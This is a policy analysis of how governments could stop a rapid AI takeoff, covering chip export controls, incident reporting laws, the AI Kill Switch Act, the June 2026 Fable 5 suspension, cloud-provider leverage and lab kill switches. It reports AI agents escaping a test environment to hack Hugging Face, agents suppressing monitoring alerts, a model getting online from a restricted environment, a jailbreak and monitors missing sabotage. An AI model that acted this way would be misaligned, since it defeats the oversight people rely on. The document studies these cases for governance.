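When the United States restricted Nvidia's best chips in 2022, the company began selling compliant versions in China, first the A800 and then the H800. In October 2023 the government extended the rules to both, and Nvidia replaced those chips with the much weaker H20. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates, added together, show how fast the change took effect.

| Quarter | Chips designed for China | H100 equivalents sold |
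|---|---|---|
| Q3 2023 | A800, H800 | 66,000 |
| Q4 2023 | A800, H800 | 23,000 |
| Q1 2024 | H20 | 21,000 |
| Q2 2024 | H20 | 33,000 |
| Q3 2024 | H20 | 41,000 |
| Q4 2024 | H20 | 49,000 |

Sales fell by about two-thirds in the quarter of the new rule. A year later, the H20 had restored about three-quarters of the lost level. The table probably understates the recovery, because it counts only arithmetic and the H20 has unusually fast memory for its computing power. By the time of the rule, Nvidia had already sold about 130,000 H100 equivalents in A800s and H800s, and the rule did not stop those chips from running.

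The US government restricted the H20 too in April 2025, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed. Later that year the government partly reversed the restriction. A supply cut can stop legal sales within weeks, but keeping them stopped has proved harder, partly because Nvidia redesigned its products and partly because the government changed its policy.

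The effect on Chinese AI took longer to appear. More than two years after the first chip controls, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which roughly matched a model OpenAI had released a little over four months earlier. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, argues that R1's performance fit known trends, because the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves about every eight months and following is easier than leading. She also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

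By late 2026 the difference in hardware was large. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to a November report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The difference in models was much smaller on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, where the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as high as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

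China is an imperfect test of a total halt because it could buy weaker chips legally, smuggle better ones and make some of its own. A worldwide stop on production would close off most of those routes, but even a perfect halt could withhold new chips no faster than they would have been delivered.

### When supply controls matter

Egan, like Sastry and colleagues, bases the case for supply controls on how narrow the chip supply chain is. The chain also has little spare capacity, and adding more is slow. SK Hynix said in October 2026 that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could ship and that its output was effectively sold out through 2029, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026). The Taiwanese company Kinsus has agreed to expand its production of substrates, the base layers on which packaged chips sit, and NVIDIA (2026) expects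 production to begin in the second half of 2027 and the added capacity to arrive in the third quarter of 2028. An actor cut off from these suppliers could not quickly find others, so hold time is the main strength of a supply cut.

The growth rates also support this case, provided the cut comes early. About 60 percent of the world's AI compute is less than a year old, so a halt a year before a takeoff would leave developers with about 40 percent of the compute they would otherwise have had when it began. Based on the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much compute speeds up an intelligence explosion, an explosion that would have taken four months would take seven to eight months if the halt came one year before it, and about 14 months if the halt came two years before. The explosion would probably also start later, because developers would have had less compute for the research leading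 up to it.

In a slow takeoff, halting chip deliveries could still greatly reduce developers' compute even after the takeoff had begun. If the takeoff lasted a year and deliveries stopped on the first day, developers would end the year with 40 percent of the compute they had expected, or 22 percent of the expected capacity to run agents. If it lasted only a few weeks, the same halt would have very little effect.

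Supply rules can also require new chips to have certain features. If every new chip had to support remote disablement and the world's AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year, chips with that feature would make up 60 percent of the total after one year and 84 percent after two.

Even in a fast takeoff, a government that shuts down installed chips has good reason to halt deliveries as well. Suppose it stops 90 percent of a developer's compute but lets new chips keep coming at the old rate, and the developer has somewhere to run them. New deliveries would double the developer's remaining compute in 38 days. At the growth rate for agent capacity, the doubling would take 23 days.

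## How quickly a state can notice a takeoff and lawfully order a stop

Before a government can order a shutdown of installed chips, someone must detect the danger, and officials must agree that it is real and have legal authority to act. The order must then reach people who can carry it out. No government has taken all these steps for a takeoff, so the best available estimates of how long they would take come from smaller emergencies and from the text of laws and bills.

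| Step | Best available evidence | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 | About 3 days until the victim noticed, 12 until the developer knew it was responsible |
| Agreement | The time a US bill allows for reconsidering a shutdown order | 5 days |
| Legal authority | Current statutes and pending bills | None if a statute already applies, otherwise months |
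| Delivery | A US directive to Anthropic in June 2026 | 1 day |

If a suitable statute is in force and the government learns of the danger as soon as the developer does, the response time is 12 + 5 + 0 + 1 = 18 days. When AI progress runs at ten times its earlier pace, a developer makes 180 days of ordinary progress in that time, enough to double algorithmic efficiency. The figure for agreement is the least well supported of the four, because no law or bill limits how long officials may argue before they act.

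### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool had raised an alert about the agents on June 27, and an internal team had seen some of the same behavior a month earlier. On-call staff looked into the alert and decided that the test could continue.

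According to OpenAI's investigation, the main attack began on July 8 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face says the hacking took place between July 9 and July 13 (Washington Examiner, *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*). Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* that Hugging Face's security team detected the intruder and ended the attack about two days later. Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said it had reported the case to law enforcement. At that point, the company did not know whose model was responsible.

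OpenAI didn't know who the intruder was either when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on July 19, and the next day the company found evidence that its own agents were the intruders. It announced this on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

It is less clear when the federal government found out. In Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026), a White House official confirmed on July 23 that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had been briefed. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had told federal authorities.

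OpenAI identified itself as the source 12 days after the main attack began and 23 days after the June alert. Better sensors would not have prevented the first 11 days of delay, because the sensor worked but the people reading it judged the danger to be small.

Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was the victim, whereas a takeoff inside one company's AI research program would have no victim to raise an alarm. The company's managers, however, would almost certainly notice a tenfold jump in their own research output and would not need a forensic investigation to find out who was behind it, so the main delay would be in telling the government.

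Managers might still misjudge what their AI systems were doing. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

### What developers have to report

Three American states and the European Union require developers to report serious incidents.

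| Law | Usual deadline | Shortest deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours | Enacted |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | 24 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | 5 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 2 days under the same code | In force |

In the three states, the 24-hour deadline applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* gives the California deadlines, and a statement by the Illinois Senate Democrats gives those for Illinois. WAND's *AI regulation*, a local television report, quotes a description of the Illinois provisions as closely mirroring New York's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the date the Illinois law takes effect. The EU's AI Act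 only requires a report without undue delay. The code of practice allows two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five after a serious cybersecurity breach, ten after a death and 15 after other serious harm.

California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so the time taken to report it adds to the time taken to detect it. If a developer used its full 15 days, the 18-day response would take 33 days. With a 72-hour deadline, it would take 21 days.

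These deadlines matter only if a takeoff counts as an incident, and it probably wouldn't. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), California treats losing control of a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The same firm found in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states share one regulatory template. The EU also defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. If a laboratory's research suddenly ran ten times faster without injuring anyone or damaging anything, the laboratory would have no incident to report under any of these laws.

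The state laws did not cover even the Hugging Face attack, and Congress has not passed a reporting law, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SB 53 lets California accept reports made under an equally strict federal rule instead of its own (text on CounselStack), but no such federal rule exists.

Every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. This is the closest thing to a regular report on internal progress. At ten times the ordinary pace, developers would make two and a half years of progress between assessments. In a takeoff lasting four months, the office might receive only one assessment before the end.

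In November 2026, a panel of experts advising California's governor proposed requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to the Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). That amount would probably rise early in a takeoff, before any accident, but developers would have to report it at least weekly for it to be of much use.

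### Agreeing that the danger is real

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive failed in three phone calls to persuade officials that they had misread a security flaw, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. That dispute was about a specific technique. An intelligence explosion could be harder to judge, because its first weeks might look much like an ordinary run of good results, and the people with the best data would work for the company that stood to lose from a shutdown.

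Officials would also have good reason to doubt any single warning. Suppose that a takeoff begins in one week out of 1,000. A warning system catches 90 percent of takeoffs and gives a false alarm in 2 percent of ordinary weeks. When the alarm sounds, the chance that a takeoff has begun is

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 4%

so about 22 alarms out of 23 are false. A second, independent signal with the same error rates would raise the chance to 67 percent. But a government that waited for both signals would miss 19 percent of takeoffs instead of 10 percent, and the waiting would use up part of the time available.

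These rates are invented, but the same problem affects warnings of any rare event. This is a reason to respond in steps. Officials could order a developer to slow its automated research after one signal and to stop it after two, so that the frequent false alarms would be less disruptive.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, with Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran as co-sponsor. The bill is not yet law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it has not been enacted when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

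The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, order a shutdown. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary could then order the company to stop running the model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down, as long as the action was proportionate to the incident.

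A company would fall under the bill if it offered a covered system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. A developer that kept all its AI in-house would therefore be exempt unless the agency changed the definitions, which the bill requires it to review within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

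A company that ignored a shutdown order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the penalty would be ruinous. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $137 million a day and might pay the penalty, particularly if it believed it was weeks from a decisive lead over its rivals. The government could also ask a federal court to enforce the order.

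A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider a stop order, and would have to comply with the order while it waited for a decision. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and not answering in that time would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days.

That sequence suits an emergency, but the bill defines an incident too narrowly for a takeoff. The Secretary could act only after a system had interfered with its own shutdown, hidden something from its monitors, escaped control, or unintentionally caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Obedient AI systems doing AI research could rapidly improve their successors without giving the Secretary grounds for an order.

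The bill also excludes events during structured testing. This might exempt a repeat of the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal evaluation. A lawyer could argue, however, that the test ended when the agents left the test environment. The drafters had a version of the bill by July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so they probably did not have that case in mind.

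The list of actions also doesn't mention training. An order to stop running a model would halt the automated researchers that depend on it. Because the list isn't exhaustive, the Secretary could also try to stop a training run, but the company might argue that a partly trained model is not yet a covered system.

The bill would probably help most with carrying out a stop order. Large developers would have to maintain a working way to shut down their models and confirm to the government when they had used it. Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI said in a statement that no current law guarantees developers can shut down their models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

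### California, the EU and the AI companies

California's plan addresses a takeoff more directly. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which the Governor of California published on November 18, include state powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A cap would let officials restrict fast automated research before it caused any harm.

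None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority". An ordinary California statute passed in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it effective at once.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require its provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the provider withdraw it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

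The EU AI Act provides for a sequence of requests, evaluations and possibly a formal dialogue with the company, which could easily take months. It also regulates what companies place on the European market and exempts research and development before that point. A developer in Texas could therefore withdraw its products from Europe and keep its automated researchers running.

Some AI companies have supported government control over development itself. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licenses. Anthropic gave a more limited endorsement when it welcomed the California report for advancing the discussion of independent testing.

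Licensing would require a developer to stop at a set point unless officials let it continue, whereas under a shutdown power research continues until officials have detected a danger and agreed on it. Slow decisions by officials would therefore delay the research under a license. A cap on self-improvement could work the same way. Both depend on defining a stopping point that a developer can't pass unnoticed, and if a developer cheated, officials would again have to detect the problem before they could act.

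### Emergency powers that already exist

If a takeoff began next month, the US government would have to rely on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. The only one it has used to take a leading model offline is export-control law, in its June directive to Anthropic. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions involving foreign interests after declaring a national emergency. But the threat must come largely from abroad, so the act is poorly suited to stopping an American company that runs American software on chips in Texas.

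The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president give defense contracts priority and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make developers report large training runs, a requirement that President Trump revoked in 2025. A president might argue that the power to allocate facilities includes taking a developer's computing power for other uses, but a court could find that reading too broad because Congress meant the law to get things produced.

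During a war or threat of war, the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities. Closing them might cut a data center's connections, but its chips could keep running. Federal emergency powers over electricity are mainly for keeping the power on.

A president could also act without a statute and claim authority from the Constitution alone. The Supreme Court limited that option in *Youngstown v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman had ordered Charles Sawyer, his Secretary of Commerce, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled 6 to 3 that Truman had no power to do so.

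Later courts have relied mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Jackson thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes. In 1947 Congress had considered authorizing the seizure of plants in labor disputes and decided against it, which counted against Truman.

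A president who shut down an AI company without a statute would probably fall into Jackson's uncertain middle category. If the AI Kill Switch Act failed, the company's lawyers could argue that Congress had refused to grant the power. A bill that ran out of time would be weak evidence of refusal, much weaker than a bill that was voted down.

*Youngstown* also shows how long an unlawful order can stay in effect. Truman seized the mills on April 8. A judge declined to block the seizure the next day, another judge ruled against it on April 29, and an appeals court let the government keep the mills while the case went on. The Supreme Court struck down the seizure on June 2, after 55 days, which is longer than some fast takeoffs would last. A president can't count on having that much time, because another judge might block the order on the first day, or a company that expected to win in court might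 refuse to obey.

Courts can also act quickly in the government's favor. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours if a state's attorney general shows that one is urgently needed. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, 118 days after the company admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. Arguing that the company is a public nuisance, he asked the court to order changes to its business practices and make it give up any profits from risky ones. A full lawsuit takes longer to prepare than an emergency request, so the 118 days show how long ordinary enforcement takes and overstate the delay in a real emergency.

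### The case against broad shutdown powers

A power that works within days leaves little time to find out whether officials are using it honestly. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, one cabinet member, whom the president can dismiss at any time, would decide whether an incident had occurred, give the order and rule on the first appeal. The president can also dismiss the officials whom the Secretary must consult, and they would have no veto. A president could use the power to punish a company that had criticized the government, or to help a competitor.

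State officials also have political interests. Newsom, who attacked President Trump when announcing California's plan, is widely expected to run for president.

False alarms would do harm even if every official acted in good faith. Businesses and public services that depended on a model would lose it without warning. A broad order could also take AI tools away from defenders during an attack, when they most needed them. Hugging Face, for example, used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by an intruder, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Companies that feared a shutdown might also become slower to report problems.

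The bill addresses some of these concerns. Orders must be proportionate, and the Secretary must report each one to Congress. The agency must consider less drastic measures, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version, as well as the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Information that companies submit would be exempt from public-records laws, which might make them more willing to report.

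In California, the state could use the shutdown power only if a company refused to contain a dangerous system itself. The panel also wants the state to license independent auditors and to consider assigning them to companies, so that companies would no longer choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

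Court review gives limited protection against an abusive shutdown order under the bill. The appeals court would have no deadline and the order would have no expiry date, so an abusive order could do most of its damage before any judge ruled on it. Suspending every order until a court approved it would prevent this, but the takeoff would continue in the meantime.

A federal judge can issue a restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side consents to an extension. A similar rule for AI would let officials stop a developer on their own authority, then give them two weeks to persuade a judge that the danger was real. An honest government with poor evidence might fail to do so, and the developer could then resume.

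## Orders to developers and cloud providers

Once officials have legal authority to order a stop, someone with access to the machines has to carry it out. The operator, either the developer itself or a cloud company that rents chips to it, can do this fastest. Operators can carry out several kinds of shutdown, and the kind that customers notice most slows research the least.

### What an operator can switch off

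| Action | Time needed | Effect on the developer's own research |
|---|---|---|
| Close public access | Under 5 hours for Anthropic in June 2026 | None |
| Revoke credentials | Probably seconds to minutes per account | Stops only the people and AI agents who lose their accounts |
| Stop jobs | 35 seconds after the decision, by OpenAI's figure | Stops every job the system is connected to |
| Isolate a cluster | Probably minutes if the controls exist, weeks if they don't | Small, because the chips keep computing |
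| Power down machines | Probably minutes to hours | Stops everything at that site |

The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes a stop system the company built for its research computers. The times marked "probably" are rough estimates.

Closing public access could even speed up research. If a developer used half its chips to serve customers and the other half for research, moving the first half to research would double its research compute.

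MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" based on credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let a person or program use a system. As Scribner describes it, an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. This works only on systems that check credentials, and only on the credentials the operator knows about.

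Stopping jobs is the most useful of the five against automated research, because it can halt both the AI systems doing the research and their experiments. It is also easy to undo. Training runs regularly save checkpoints (copies of the partly trained model), so a developer can resume a stopped run with little loss. The stop lasts only as long as the developer obeys or an inspector keeps checking.

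Isolating a cluster, which means cutting its network connections, helps mainly against a model that is trying to get out.

### June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity work. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests.

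Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

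| Eastern time, June 12 | Event |
|---|---|
| Morning | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 1:00 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both versions down |
| 2:30 pm | The deadline passes with both still online |
| 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon tells its cloud customers that they are losing access |
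| 9:59 pm | Fable 5 stops answering |

Axios got its account of the morning talks from an official and its account of the 1 pm call from an Anthropic source. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the letter's arrival time.

The last entry is unusually precise because the programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the model replied just before 9:58 and returned an error a minute later. The error came 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived, and 69 minutes after the suspension notice in Pulsetic's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Even if research ran at ten times its usual pace, the longer delay would equal only about two days of ordinary progress.

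The technical work may have taken much less time than that, since Anthropic's executives were still arguing with officials after learning that controls were coming. The company also had to cut off customers who reached the model through other companies. It had asked Amazon, which offered the model through its cloud, to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* announced the same for customers of another reseller.

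### How an order about foreigners became a global shutdown

The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including those inside the United States. It did not order the company to switch anything off. American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country, which lawyers call a "deemed export", much like shipping it overseas. The requirement therefore also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

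*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. A company that had already verified which customers were American could have kept serving them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks.

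The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that a particular export needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip companies about specific buyers, but never one this broad. The letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's own regulations let it require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

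Both are hard to apply to a model that users reach over the internet. The department issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the underlying technology isn't transferred. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department doesn't already have that power. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

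Four House members also questioned the procedure. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires, and what would make it lift the controls. One of them, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

### Two accounts of a refusal

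The administration blames Anthropic for the order. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying "our hands were tied" and cites another source who described Anthropic's opening position as a flat no. Trust was already low. A few weeks earlier, officials had threatened export controls over a foreign organization with access to Mythos that, according to the White House, had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut that customer off quickly when asked.

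By Anthropic's account, the government had approved Fable 5's release and then, without explaining the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw it. The source denied that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. The company argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that probably no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

The two accounts may describe the same conversation. If officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, as press reports at the time suggested, Anthropic could have refused that demand while still offering to fix the specific flaw. Later evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the flaw was, although most of it comes from the company's own tests. Several weaker models found the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In the one case where Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, every model Anthropic tested could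 do the same.

Neither side disputes that the models stayed online while officials were only asking and went offline after officials issued an order. Herrera and Nolan report that the letter warned of criminal and civil penalties. The most useful lesson for a state that wants to stop a developer quickly is that a weak legal claim, backed by the threat of penalties, worked within an evening after hours of persuasion had failed.

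The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and for its own foreign employees, but he reserved the right to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also rejected more harmless requests. Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

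### What June did not test

Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, so the 4 hours and 38 minutes apply to a cooperative company. Nobody knows how long the government would have needed to enforce the order against a developer that kept its servers running and went to court.

The order also did little to restrict the company's research. It did not mention training, and American employees could lawfully keep using both models. Losing the help of foreign colleagues for two weeks may have slowed them, since many of the company's staff are foreign-born. But AI systems have no nationality, so running several thousand automated researchers on American chips, supervised by American citizens, would export nothing and need no license.

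Neither model resisted. Fable 5 ran on machines that Anthropic and its partners controlled, so they were able to stop it. An order to a developer does not stop a model that someone has already copied to other hardware.

### Cloud contracts

If a developer refuses an order, the state can turn to the company that owns the chips the developer uses. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented most of their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, which gives those providers a great deal of leverage over them. On December 26, 2024, a power failure in one provider's data center disrupted ChatGPT for nearly eight hours, and OpenAI could not move its databases to another region without the provider's manual help. The outage also shows the limits of one provider's leverage, because an OpenAI service that let other companies' software generate text kept working throughout.

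Standard cloud contracts let providers suspend customers quickly. Amazon's contract has long let the company suspend a customer immediately on notice if the customer's activity poses a security risk or could expose Amazon to liability. It also lets Amazon end the contract to comply with a government request. The largest developers negotiate their own terms, mostly in private, and these may protect them better. A provider that wrongly cut off one of them could face a very large damages claim, so it would probably want a binding order before acting.

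Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, because of posts that encouraged violence. It gave Parler about a day's notice. The site went offline early on January 11, and ten days later a judge declined to order Amazon to restore service. Parler returned on February 15 with another host, after five weeks offline. A frontier AI developer would find it much harder to replace its cloud provider, because few companies have tens of thousands of spare AI chips.

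Governments can also cause a suspension indirectly. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week of suspending them. Microsoft acted fast because suppliers can be penalized for violating sanctions, while it faced no comparable penalty for being too cautious until Nayara sued.

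Customer-identification rules, like those banks already follow, would help governments target orders to cloud providers more precisely. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without making the rule final. The rule would have been useful against foreign buyers hiding behind shell companies, but it would have added little against a leading American developer, whose cloud providers already know who it is. An AI agent might also rent chips under a false name, and checks that covered only customers who declared themselves foreign could miss it.

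Cloud providers can also help governments before a shutdown. Amazon, which was both an investor in Anthropic and a cloud provider to it, gave the warning that led to the June order. A provider can't necessarily see what a developer is computing, but it can see how many chips the developer is using and how quickly that number is growing.

Orders to cloud providers become less useful as developers come to own their data centers. Google trains its Gemini models on its own machines, Meta owns much of what it uses, and Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus sites for itself. Ordering Google's cloud division to cut off Google's AI researchers would amount to ordering Google itself. If Google refused, there would be no separate provider to cut off access, and the government would have to go to court or act through the electricity supply.

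Partial ownership helps a developer too. Suppose a company owns 30 percent of its chips, rents the other 70 percent, and uses half of the total for research. If every landlord cut it off at once, it could move all its own chips to research and keep

30 / 50 = 60 percent

of its earlier research compute. The cloud lever would have had a reach of 70 percent, but it would have taken away only 40 percent of the compute used for research. Missing one landlord would make the result worse.

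### The laboratories' own brakes

OpenAI halted internal research several times in 2026 without being ordered to, which is the best evidence that a developer can do so. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), in July the company gave some staff a model designed to work on long tasks, saw kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed, and paused access.

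OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately paused advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let the work resume one workload at a time. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. These pauses show that a company can stop some research at once and keep it stopped for weeks, at what OpenAI called great cost. But OpenAI chose what to pause, and smaller training runs continued.

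OpenAI's monitoring system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert is among the most serious, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they don't, they are expected to pause the activity. Including the 35-second stop at the end, the whole sequence takes about an hour. Stopping is now the default, whereas staff could previously dismiss a warning and carry on, as they did in June. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

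The rule did not guarantee a quick stop. On September 20, a month after OpenAI announced the rule, an internal research model got online from a restricted training environment. OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed and the company paused training.

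Control Room, which OpenAI described in November, addresses that kind of failure. It connects to every research workload in which a model produces output, including the sampling that reinforcement learning depends on, and the output stops if Control Room itself breaks down. An AI system that disabled Control Room would therefore halt its own work, as long as the system was still running inside OpenAI's research infrastructure. However, an ordinary fault could also interrupt all that research at once. Control Room may also miss pretraining, the first and longest phase of building a model, because the model is learning from existing text and doesn't need to generate any.

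Scribner reports that OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". This would remove the half hour of human deliberation, but it would make the company depend even more on its monitors. The monitors rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. Research by Anthropic and others has found that this reasoning does not always reflect what drives the model's behavior (Fortune, 2026).

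Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether AI monitors notice sabotage. In one test, a monitor reviewed each of 40 simulated attacks ten times. It caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has fixed.

In a takeoff, better monitors would still miss AI systems that are doing research as instructed. OpenAI's monitors look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. Instructed research is none of these, and it is not an incident under the AI Kill Switch Act either, so the 30-minute clock would never start.

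## Cutting the electricity of data centers

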